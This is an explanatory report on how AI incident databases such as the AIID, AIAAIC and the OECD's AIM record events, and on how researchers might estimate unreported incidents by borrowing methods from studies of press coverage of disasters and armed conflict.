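# Estimating unreported AI incidents from the pattern of reported ones

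## How AI incidents are recorded and what a count can show

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in actual harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, or a false facial recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong person. Several public databases have collected such events since the late 2010s, mostly from news articles, and researchers, journalists and governments now cite their totals. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three of these databases and, after removing duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

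The databases hold only some of the incidents that occurred in those years, because journalists don't cover every event and the people and programs that fill the databases miss some of what journalists do cover. Records of tornadoes and armed conflict have similar gaps, and researchers have estimated the number of missing events from the pattern of the recorded ones. Doing the same for AI incidents requires knowing how an event comes to be recorded in a database.

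### Three databases

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the start of the AI Incident Database (AIID) to late 2018. McGregor built it with help from the Partnership on AI, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organization founded for the purpose, now runs it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' definition of an incident, which includes alleged harm and "near harm". For instance, the database has an entry for Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. Contributors submit links, and human editors decide what counts as an incident and which reports (single articles, filings or posts) belong to it.

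*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84%. The contributors' correspondence with the database suggests that most of them submit what they come across in their ordinary reading, though some also run keyword alerts and searches. The collection is still fairly small. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports for October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents the following spring. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the newest entry at the end of July 2026 as number 1618, although ID numbers are only a rough guide to the count.

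The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open public-interest resource, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone may propose an entry. According to the submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC will review submissions against set criteria and is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies to which a system's opacity contributed. A public controversy over an algorithm may therefore qualify even if no one can show that it caused harm. An older notice, beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, names Charlie Pownall as the founder and mentions more than 1,000 entries. A newer figure is available only for AIAAIC and the AIID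 combined, in which Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 distinct incidents as of September 2026.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news platform, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". AIM retrieves about 1,000 events a day that carry tags such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and each event takes the most common label. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar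 existing entries and merges it with any that match.

A hazard here is an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm but did not. In spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). AIM's live page showed a combined total of about 19,565 in early December, up from 14,652 in early May. That is about 23 new entries a day, which falls between the two daily averages (10 and 30) on the methodology page. The hazard label is broad. The December page applies it to Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and to a talk in which the Greek prime minister cautioned students about deepfakes. Quoting the combined total as the number of harmful events therefore overstates that number considerably.

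All three collections draw on public news reports, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out, but they define harm, risk and incident differently. The choice of database can change n by more than a factor of ten. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly could have been, taking 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so part of that gap may be due to which copy of an incident they kept.

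One entry also does not always represent one harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between recording this as a single incident and recording one for each family. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they searched the AIID for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. Of the 12 matching entries they found for 2025, most described one person or one safety test, but a few were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The estimated number of harms represented by the 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

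### One incident, six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. To see what each filter does, suppose a home-care agency uses a machine-learning system to plan its nurses' rounds. The system drops a diabetic patient from the list for two days, and she ends up in hospital.

First, someone has to detect the harm. The patient's doctor may well attribute her collapse to diabetes and never ask about the missed visits. If the missed visits are discovered, the agency has to attribute them to the planning system, though it would more naturally blame a clerk or a staff shortage. Then a record has to exist and survive. A manager might settle the matter by telephone, or the software might overwrite its logs at the end of the month.

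The next step is disclosure, which the agency has good reasons to avoid. McGregor explains that a company's written account of a harm may become evidence against it in a lawsuit, so the organizations best placed to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them. So far, laws require disclosure only for narrow classes of event. Allmendinger and colleagues offer some evidence that companies rarely volunteer the information. They matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Those filings are for investors, and a company may admit a failure elsewhere, such as to a customer or a safety regulator. Still, in most cases the news probably has to come from someone else, such as a victim, lawyer, employee or reporter.

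If the patient's daughter goes to the local newspaper and it runs a story, the incident becomes public, but a database still has to capture it. For AIM, Event Registry must carry the newspaper and attach an AI-related tag to the story, which is far from certain if the reporter wrote "scheduling software" throughout. For the AIID, a contributor has to see the article and think of submitting it. Here too, incidents far from the people who do the reading are less likely to be recorded.

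The last filter is each database's scope. Hospital treatment is a harm to health, so both databases should accept the case as an incident. If a neighbour had brought insulin in time, AIID editors could still have entered it as a near harm, but under AIM's definitions it would have been a hazard.

Recording an incident takes time. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a harm began with the date under which a database listed it, for incidents where they knew both. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of these incidents it was 485 days or more. In the summer of 2026, the AIID added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. A low count for recent months may mean only that databases have not yet added the incidents.

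### What a count leaves open

The six filters reduce to a short formula. Let N be the number of incidents that occurred and n the number in the database. Let c, the coverage probability, be the chance that an incident becomes public as an AI incident at all, and let r, the capture probability, be the chance that a public incident enters the database. Then, on average,

n = N × c × r.

The recording probability, p, is the product c × r, and the unrecorded fraction is 1 − n/N. Detection, attribution, recording and disclosure determine c, and capture and scope determine r. N must use the same definition of an incident as n, or the estimate will count events that the database deliberately excludes as missing. The formula also assumes that each entry is a distinct, genuine incident, but some entries are duplicates or composites.

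If 20% of 1,000 incidents become public (c = 0.2) and the database captures 30% of those (r = 0.3), it will contain 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 60 entries. The recording probability is 6%, so 94% of the incidents are missing. Moderate losses at each filter can produce these rates without any coordinated concealment. If an incident has a two-in-three chance of passing each of the first four filters, c is about 0.2, and a 55% chance at each of the remaining two makes r about 0.3.

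The 6% is an average, and the chance of being recorded can vary widely between incidents. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 incidents are severe and have a 22% chance of entering the database, while the other 800 are minor and have a 2% chance. The database again has 60 entries, 44 severe and 16 minor. Nearly three-quarters of its entries are severe, although only a fifth of all the incidents were.

An analyst, of course, works in the other direction, starting from n and wanting N. One equation with two unknowns has no unique solution. The AIID's 1,460 incidents fit every row of this table equally well:

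| If the recording probability were | the number of incidents would be | and the unrecorded fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,920 | 50% |
| 6% | about 24,300 | 94% |
| 1% | 146,000 | 99% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind will not solve it. Even if the count were always exactly 60, it could come from 120 incidents with a recording probability of 50% or from 6,000 with a recording probability of 1%. Random variation matters much less. If 1,000 incidents each have a 6% chance of being recorded, independently of one another, the number of entries has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 7.5, so the count would usually fall between 45 and 75. The count does provide a lower bound on the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues use database counts in this way, arguing that under-reporting is so heavy that even a database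 with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms.

Changes in the count over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cited AIID figures showing a 50% year-over-year rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 in an article about AI's growing potential for harm. That rise could mean that N grew by half while p stayed constant, that N stayed constant while p rose from 4% to 6%, or that N tripled while p halved.

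In one recent case at the AIID, r clearly changed. While working through reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton went back to collect earlier local incidents that foreign media had ignored. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026 had listed 108 new incident IDs for the previous three months, and the batch for May to July contained 148. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase. Those entries could have appeared without any change in Kosovo, and Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

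Even a correct N would not show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because N also depends on exposure, the amount of AI use in which harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two for the self-harm conversations. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot traffic, they calculated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, a much larger increase than in bad responses. The estimates are rough, since they extend one company's numbers to the whole market, but by these estimates risk rose if measured by the number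 of bad responses and fell if measured by their rate.

To estimate the total number of incidents (N) from the number recorded (n), an analyst must add either an assumption about how the probability of being recorded (p) varies between incidents or a second source on the same events. Other fields have estimators that do this using patterns in severity, distance and repetition, but no published study appears to have applied them to an AI incident database.

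Severity helps if the largest events are nearly always recorded and event sizes follow a regular curve. An analyst can then fit the curve to the large events and estimate how many small ones occurred. Distance helps if the record is close to complete near the observers and events are about as common farther away, because the drop in entries with distance then shows how many events go unrecorded. Repetition helps when two databases collect incidents independently. If they share most of their incidents, few are likely to be missing from both, and the smaller the overlap, the more are likely to be missing. The number of reports per incident can be used similarly, since many incidents with a single report each suggest many more with none.

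## Which events the press reports, and which it leaves out

All of these methods make assumptions about which events are more likely to be recorded. Researchers outside AI can test such assumptions because disasters and battles are often also recorded elsewhere, such as in an official inventory or a military log. Comparing the news with that second record mostly gives information about c, the chance that an event becomes public. Deaths and nearness both make an event more likely to be reported, although nearness can mean several things. The pattern also depends on whether journalists never heard of an event or knew about it and left it out.

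### How many deaths an event needs

*Reporting on Deaths* (Burdach, 1988) compared the space that a Munich newspaper gave to fatal accidents with the number of victims and how far away the accidents happened. The average space per death fell with distance in a nearly log-linear way. In one common sense of that term, this means it fell by about as much between 10 km and 100 km as between 100 km and 1,000 km. Burdach measured only the space given to accident reports, so the study does not show how many accidents the newspaper ignored.

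A convenient way to express the trade-off is to ask how many deaths two events need for equal coverage. Suppose coverage is proportional to Dᵃ / xᵇ for an event with D deaths at distance x. Two events then get equal coverage when

D₂ / D₁ = (x₂ / x₁)^(b/a).

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, an event 100 times as far away needs ten times as many deaths.

Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and US Disaster Relief* (2007) estimated how many people had to die in different kinds of disaster to get the same US television news coverage between 1968 and 2002. A disaster in Africa had to kill about 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe, according to the summary of the study in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The type of disaster mattered even more. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) reports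 the study's finding that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano. Part of this gap may exist because eruptions are sudden and easy to film, while famines develop gradually. The number of deaths is only one component of salience (the features that make coverage likely).

These ratios are probably best read as orders of magnitude. Cai and colleagues tested an adapted version of the keyword search that Eisensee and Strömberg used to match articles to disasters. For some events, as few as 21% of the matches were correct.

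Their own study used 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020, drawn from three databases: EM-DAT, an international disaster inventory; the US Geological Survey's earthquake records; and the Global Terrorism Database. A program searched 42 million news articles in English, Spanish and French for each event. It kept articles that appeared within a week of the event's start and mentioned both the country and the type of event. A language model then checked the headline and first three sentences to determine whether each article discussed the event.

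The search found 27,441 articles, and ten disasters account for more than half of them. The median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French, though the French collection was by far the smallest. These figures overstate how fully the press covers such events, because the researchers kept only attacks that had more than ten casualties or were among the three worst in their country, and the terrorism database relies on media reports.

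Death toll was the strongest predictor of disaster coverage, but some events got far more or less coverage than their death tolls would suggest. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and produced 2,617 articles, while an earthquake in Turkey that killed 41 produced 1,100. Coverage also depended on the country. To get equal attention in the US press, a disaster in Nigeria had to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia, and a terrorist attack had to kill 21 times as many. The six months studied coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the exact multiples may not hold in other years.

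An estimate of missing events depends on whether each event got any coverage at all, which article counts show only indirectly. Two older studies address this more directly. Peterson (1981) followed 5,466 events and found that 15% of them appeared in *The Times* of London. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, used newspapers from across the country to list US civil disorders in 1968 and 1969. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together had covered fewer than half of them. The two papers favoured intense disorders, and their selection also depended on distance and city size, among other things. Because the list came from newspapers, it omits any disorder that no newspaper reported, so the two papers' true share was presumably even lower.

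### Which kind of distance matters

A country can be distant in kilometres, wealth or culture, and these tend to go together. For German readers, Switzerland is close in all three. Separating their effects requires data on many countries, and the results of the studies that have tried it do not fully agree.

*International news flows theory revisited through a space-time interaction model* (2020) shows the effect of geographic distance most clearly. It analyses 321,269 foreign news stories that 31 newspapers published in 2015. Its model multiplies several factors to estimate a country's share of a newspaper's foreign news. The expected share rises with the country's area, population density, wealth and political status, and falls with the distance between its capital and that of the newspaper's country. Distance reduced coverage in every week of the year. A shared language increased it every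 week, but not always by a statistically significant amount. The strength of these effects varied between newspapers. Many French- and Spanish-language papers concentrated on neighbouring countries, while one group of mostly North American papers paid more attention to large emerging powers such as China and Russia.

Cai and colleagues give wealth a larger role. In their data on US coverage, disasters in Africa did not receive significantly less attention once the model included gross domestic product (GDP). This suggests that the penalty Eisensee and Strömberg found for African disasters may partly reflect poverty. Trade had little clear effect on disaster coverage, but across reporting countries it did predict coverage of terrorist attacks in the English, French and Spanish-language press. A shared official language was associated with more disaster coverage in the Spanish-language press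 but made no clear difference in English or French.

The two studies differ partly because their models include different variables. The newspaper study leaves out trade, migration and tourism on the grounds that these themselves depend on distance. If distance affects coverage partly through them, the distance coefficient includes that part of the effect. The final models in Cai and colleagues include trade, investment, and shared borders and continents, but not distance in kilometres. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a distance coefficient from one of these studies to another set of events without checking what else was in the model.

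In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) studied coverage from one country over a much longer period, using 54,806 German-language articles about landslides abroad from 2000 to 2024. They grouped the articles into 4,567 "news events", each a run of days with coverage of landslides in a single country and no gap longer than four days. They then compared the distribution of these events with the landslides listed in EM-DAT and with the number predicted by a World Bank hazard map.

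| | Share of German news events | Share in EM-DAT | Share predicted by the hazard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35.9% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Asia | 31.8% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| Africa | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| High-income countries | 47.8% | 17.0% | 28.0% |

Europe's share of the news was more than four times its share in either outside measure. Madureira and colleagues suggest that German newspapers report minor landslides in Europe, such as those that only block a road, which fall below EM-DAT's threshold for inclusion. This would fit the idea that more distant events must be more severe to get coverage. EM-DAT's threshold can't fully explain the gap, though, because the hazard map has no such threshold and gives Europe almost the same share as EM-DAT does.

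Whether the press appears to neglect a region can depend on which outside record one uses for comparison. Africa's share of landslide coverage in German newspapers is below its share in EM-DAT but above the share that the hazard map predicts, so the newspapers appear to neglect African landslides only in the first comparison. Madureira and colleagues leave the separate effects of geographic, economic and cultural proximity to future work. Zerback and Holzleitner studied German newspaper reports on 119 armed conflicts between 1992 and 2013 and found that geographical distance influenced coverage.

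An event also competes for coverage with whatever else is happening. In April 2015, the earthquake in Nepal interrupted the press's growing interest in the deaths of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. Most of the 31 newspapers also quickly lost interest in the war in Yemen. For two weeks, a poor and remote country dominated the foreign pages, reversing the usual advantage of rich countries. Two identical events a week apart can therefore have quite different chances of coverage.

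On January 7, 2015, gunmen killed 12 people at the offices of *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, and a bomb killed at least 38 in Yemen. The Nation's *Lives Fit for Print* counted over 22,000 articles about the Paris attack and 565 about the one in Yemen, or more than 120 times as many per death. Distance alone does not explain the difference, because the Paris attack was also a rare event with journalists among its targets. In a broader analysis of about 25 million articles from leading news sites, Shaver, Dantas and Kaur found that how often major international issues were reported was only modestly related to their human costs.

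### Checking conflict data against official records

Disaster inventories draw partly on press reports, which makes them a weaker check on press coverage. Armies and police forces keep logs for their own purposes, and researchers can now use some of them. These logs also have gaps and biases, but they don't leave out events because a newspaper wasn't interested.

Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used military records from Afghanistan to examine a claim that mobile-phone coverage increases violence. Media reports did show more violence in areas with phone coverage, but comparing them with the military records showed that this was partly because the media reported a larger share of the violence there. Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks, and the press reports 30 in the district without a phone signal and 45 in the district with one. A researcher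 using only press reports would wrongly conclude that the district with a signal had 50% more attacks.

Weidmann also ran a diagnostic test on data from Africa, where an earlier study had linked phones to violence, and found a pattern consistent with reporting bias driving much of the effect. One way to look for such a bias is to compare attacks by severity. Reporters will probably learn of an attack that kills dozens even if nobody nearby has a phone, so an effect that comes from reporting should be weaker among the deadliest attacks.

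In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann describes matching 1,077 media reports of lethal clashes between the Taliban and Coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 to entries in the military database, and comparing their locations and casualty numbers. The military locations came from GPS, which makes them a strong check on accuracy. Every matched event had already made the news, so the comparison can show how accurately the press describes events but not which ones it leaves out.

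The same limitation applies to evidence from Africa that communications make little difference. Among events of political violence there from 2008 to 2010 in the records of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the predicted chance that reports gave the exact day was 77% for an event 10 km by road from the nearest internet access, and 73% for one 100 km away. This small difference is reassuring for anybody using the dates, but it is much weaker evidence about missing events. Attacks that no reporter heard of are not in the records, so many could be missing even if the recorded ones lose little detail. Eyewitnesses, however, were the source for 16% of reports in a sample from 1992 and 1993 and 41% in 2008 to 2010, which suggests that better communications had let reporters reach a wider range of people.

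*News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver, 2022) extended the comparison to administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. The news-based datasets under-reported non-deadly violence in particular, and under-reporting also varied with the intensity of the violence, the weapon, the target and the perpetrator. Shaver then repeated analyses from leading economics and political science journals, replacing the original administrative records with news-based data, and could not reproduce most of the results. More news-based entries would not necessarily have helped, because the missing events differed systematically from the recorded ones.

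Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, searched local media, non-profit and government sources for extrajudicial attacks in Israel and Palestine since 2000. Three existing datasets contained 4,516 attacks, and the local sources added 4,191. Of the combined total, the existing datasets had 72% of the fatal attacks and 50% of the non-fatal ones. They had almost every attack with a gun and almost none with rocks. They also covered attacks inside Israel better than those in the occupied West Bank, and attacks by Palestinians better than those by Israelis. The 72% and 50% are likely to be overestimates, because the total excludes attacks that no source recorded.

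Severe events are more likely to be recorded, but some are still missed. More than a quarter of the fatal attacks were missing from datasets that researchers routinely use, even though the conflict is one of the most heavily reported in the world. An estimate that assumes all fatal events were recorded would start from too low a count in this case.

### Not hearing of an event and not printing it

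*Two Wrongs Make a Right*, by Cook, Blas and colleagues, describes two common explanations for missing reports. Journalists may have no chance to learn of an event, for example because the nearest reporter is too far away. Or they may learn of it but be unwilling to publish, because they consider it minor, expect no audience for it or work for an outlet with a political bias.

Most comparisons with official records can't separate the two, since a missing article looks the same either way. Shaver and colleagues got around this by contracting seven freelance journalists in five countries to log every incident of political violence or unrest they learned of, whether or not they thought it newsworthy. The researchers then compared these logs with the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), a large dataset built mostly from news reports. The third column contains ranges because some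 matches were uncertain.

| Country | Incidents the journalists logged | Of these, missing from ACLED | Comparable ACLED entries for the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 184 | 113–140 | 587 |
| Peru | 34 | 19–21 | 169 |
| Zimbabwe | 31 | 18–20 | 24 |
| South Africa | 19 | 7–10 | 194 |
| Mozambique | 18 | 4–9 | 30 |

Altogether, between 56% and 70% of the incidents were missing from ACLED even though at least one working journalist knew of them. The missing incidents in Pakistan included dozens of deaths, and many of the missing attacks were in the province of Balochistan. Lack of opportunity can't be the main reason for these gaps, at least for these journalists. Some of the incidents may have appeared in a local outlet that ACLED did not pick up, which would be a failure of capture (r), not coverage (c). The percentages are also too uncertain to apply elsewhere because there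 were only one or two journalists per country.

Interviews with reporters and editors suggest why so much goes unpublished. One said that if nobody died, there was "much less chance that we are going to be writing about it". Frequent events can drop out of the news even when they are deadly. Another interviewee explained that attacks on the security forces in Burkina Faso no longer made international headlines because they happened too often. The threshold for coverage also depends on the medium. A protest might need thousands of participants to get a text story, while photographers and video crews would cover one with as few as fifteen. In one month, the Associated Press planned to cover 65 protests and similar events, 25 of them with pictures or video but no text.

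Politics can make the same event more likely to be reported in one country and less likely in another. Baum and Zhukov's *Filtering Revolution* compared coverage of the 2011 Libyan uprising in newspapers from 113 countries. Newspapers in non-democratic states under-reported protests, largely ignored government atrocities and over-reported atrocities by rebels. Newspapers in democratic states showed the reverse pattern. Because all the newspapers were covering the same uprising, the differences are hard to attribute to what reporters could find out.

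The freelancers' comments also show the limits of contracting journalists to log incidents. One said that most cases of political violence took place in remote rural areas where victims did not report them. Another described restrictions that the Pakistani military had imposed on the media. Journalists can't log incidents they never hear of, so their logs capture fairly well what the press is unwilling to report but miss much of what it is unable to report.

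The distinction matters for estimation because the two causes can produce the same number of reports while leaving out different events. A hypothetical district has 100 attacks, of which 80 killed one person each and 20 killed ten or more. In one scenario, reporters hear of 40% of the attacks of each size and report all of those. In the other, they hear of every attack but report all the large ones and only a quarter of the small ones.

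| | Attacks with one death | Attacks with ten or more deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Recorded if reporters hear of only 40% | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Recorded if editors omit most small attacks | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When editors omit small attacks, the record includes all the large attacks but few of the small ones. An analyst could use the 20 large attacks as a fixed point and work out how many small ones are missing. When reporters hear of only 40% of attacks, whatever their size, the recorded attacks have the same mix of sizes as the real ones. An analyst therefore can't detect the gap from severity, and one who assumed that the 8 recorded large attacks were all of them would miss more than half. Real cases lie between these two, because reporters are more likely to hear of a massacre than of a single death.

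How far sources agree also depends on why events go unreported. If a region is cut off, most outlets will miss the same events, and their agreement may make the record look complete. Editorial choices vary more, so one outlet often reports events that another leaves out. If the local press reported many events that the international press left out, this suggests the international press was unwilling to cover them, although the local press is also limited where a government controls it.

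The press is less likely to learn of an event far from a reporter, a road or a phone signal, and less willing to print one far from its audience. These two distances can differ. During the Iraq War, a bombing in Baghdad might happen within earshot of foreign correspondents, yet one interviewee said that the deaths of ten Iraqis were not worth a story in the *New York Times*. A rockslide in a remote Alpine valley can be hard for a reporter to reach and still interest readers in Munich. An analyst who measures distance from the wrong place may find that reporting does not fall off with distance, and conclude that few events are missing.

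## Who is close enough for an AI incident to be recorded

A landslide happens in one place, so a researcher can measure how far it is from the nearest reporter or from a newspaper's readers. An AI incident may involve several places. For example, a company in California trains a model, a bank in Lagos uses it to screen loan applicants, and the applicants it wrongly rejects live in towns that no national newspaper covers. Whether anyone records the harm probably depends less on physical distance than on how well connected the people affected are to the developer, to the media, and to lawyers, researchers or advocates who could take up their case.

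### The developer

Someone harmed by an AI system may live in the developer's home country, use the developer's product directly, or at least know the developer's name. An analyst can often code these features from a database entry, then compare a country's or company's share of the records with its share of AI use.

The AIAAIC Repository held 905 incidents in May 2024. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that 424 of them (47%) were listed under the United States, 59 under Britain and 53 under China. The three countries together made up 59% of the total. Mengesha and colleagues put the US share of ChatGPT's users at about 18%. If that is a fair measure of AI use, the United States had about four times as many recorded incidents per user as the rest of the world. Part of the difference comes from the country field, which can refer to where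 an incident originated as well as to where it did harm. An American chatbot that misleads someone in Peru might count as a US incident.

A few companies also appear repeatedly. In the AIID that month, Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise had deployed the systems in 156 of 657 incidents, or 24%. More recently, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to US securities filings. The 76% overstates the concentration, because three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in their full collection involve no company that files with the US regulator. The five companies' matched incidents are about 16% of the full collection. OpenAI, which does not file, is linked to more incidents than any filer except Alphabet.

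Fame is only one explanation for these numbers. The same companies have so many users that they would probably dominate a complete record too. To isolate the effect of fame, a researcher would have to compare similar failures at well-known and obscure companies, but the failures at obscure companies are the most likely to be missing from the record.

The type of product also affects coverage. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), the students Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian grouped the AIID's reports by their wording. Self-driving cars formed a distinct cluster in every period. Reports about robots were prominent between 2015 and 2018 and then declined sharply, while reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. The students interpreted the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' attention.

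Many AI systems are components the public never sees. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which examines India, argues that voluntary, general-purpose databases under-report failures in critical infrastructure. If a model that manages traffic on a mobile network causes dropped calls in one district, customers will complain about the signal. The operator may know that the model was responsible but has little reason to report it.

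Being close to the developer would help most if developers reported their own failures, but companies had reported only 1.7% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. The researchers also used a more lenient test, whether the filings mentioned the general type of risk. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned it neither beforehand nor in the next filing. Companies had mentioned the risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving systems they only supplied, compared with 24% of those involving systems they only used. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system often deals directly with the people the system harms, yet such organizations seem less likely to warn investors about the risk.

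Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for any formal public response to an incident, a weaker form of openness than reporting the incident first. In March 2025, 48 of the AIID's 962 incidents (5%) had one. The AIID only began tagging responses in 2023, but the share among incidents added since then was still only 5.8%. Incidents at famous companies therefore seem to become public mainly because other people are watching those companies.

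That attention can extend to harms far from the company's headquarters. Allmendinger and colleagues' collection includes a November 2024 incident in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could measure their own losses and knew how to publicize them.

### The media

According to Agarwal and Nene, the AIID in 2024 held 143 reports from *The Guardian*, 95 from *The Verge* and 94 from the *New York Times*. Its eight most frequent sources all publish mainly in English, and two of them, *The Verge* and *Wired*, specialize in technology. A country without specialist technology outlets probably has fewer reporters who would suspect that an AI system caused a wrong bill or a cancelled benefit.

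Which incidents get recorded also depends a lot on what a small group of contributors reads. In the same data, four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. Richards and colleagues found that most contributors had submitted only one report, while the most prolific were current or former editors. By spring 2026, the 123 named contributors had sent an average of 40 submissions each. If a contributor who reads Portuguese stops submitting, entries from Brazil could fall even if nothing changes in Brazil. Conversely, one editor's search for incidents in Kosovo added a cluster of entries. Some contributors now use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. This should help, although they still have to know which sources to check.

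One way to measure the effect of language is to compare the date of an incident's first local report with the date of its first report in English. Another is to count the entries that have no English-language report. If there are very few, the database is probably missing incidents that the English-language press ignored.

Even outlets that publish in English differ in which AI harms they cover. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model identified 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories. The table shows how often articles from each country mentioned the three most common categories, and one article could mention several.

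| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. Harms from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received the least coverage, averaging 8.3% of articles per country.

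In the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-biased mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-biased outlets. On discrimination, right-biased outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting the American founders as people of colour, while left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. A database whose contributors all read outlets on one side would probably collect a different set of incidents.

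Allaham and colleagues counted articles about risks but had no outside record of the harms that occurred. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in how people use AI there. The sample also favours stories that are explicitly about AI, because the search terms came from *New York Times* articles and AIID reports. A story that only mentioned "the computer" would probably not have matched.

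### A way to be heard

Some people harmed by AI have no lawyer, university researcher or advocacy group to turn to. An analyst could measure access to such help by noting who first made each incident public, for instance through a lawsuit, an academic audit or a charity's report, and by counting the organizations in each country that do such work.

Corporate filings offer some indirect evidence. When an incident harmed individuals or organizations, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident in 41% of cases. The share was 53% for harm to groups and 78% for harm to society. It was 98% for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. They suggest that victims of discrimination or privacy violations can complain, claim compensation or stop using the service, which makes the harm costly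 for the company. People rarely have a claim when the harm is to the public at large.

All of these incidents were already in a database, so the percentages show what companies tell investors, not what the databases miss. The same reasoning probably applies to the news, since a lawsuit gives a reporter a named victim, documents and a date. Filings have also become more complete, with the share of incidents whose risk type they omit falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms that share has stayed close to 100%.

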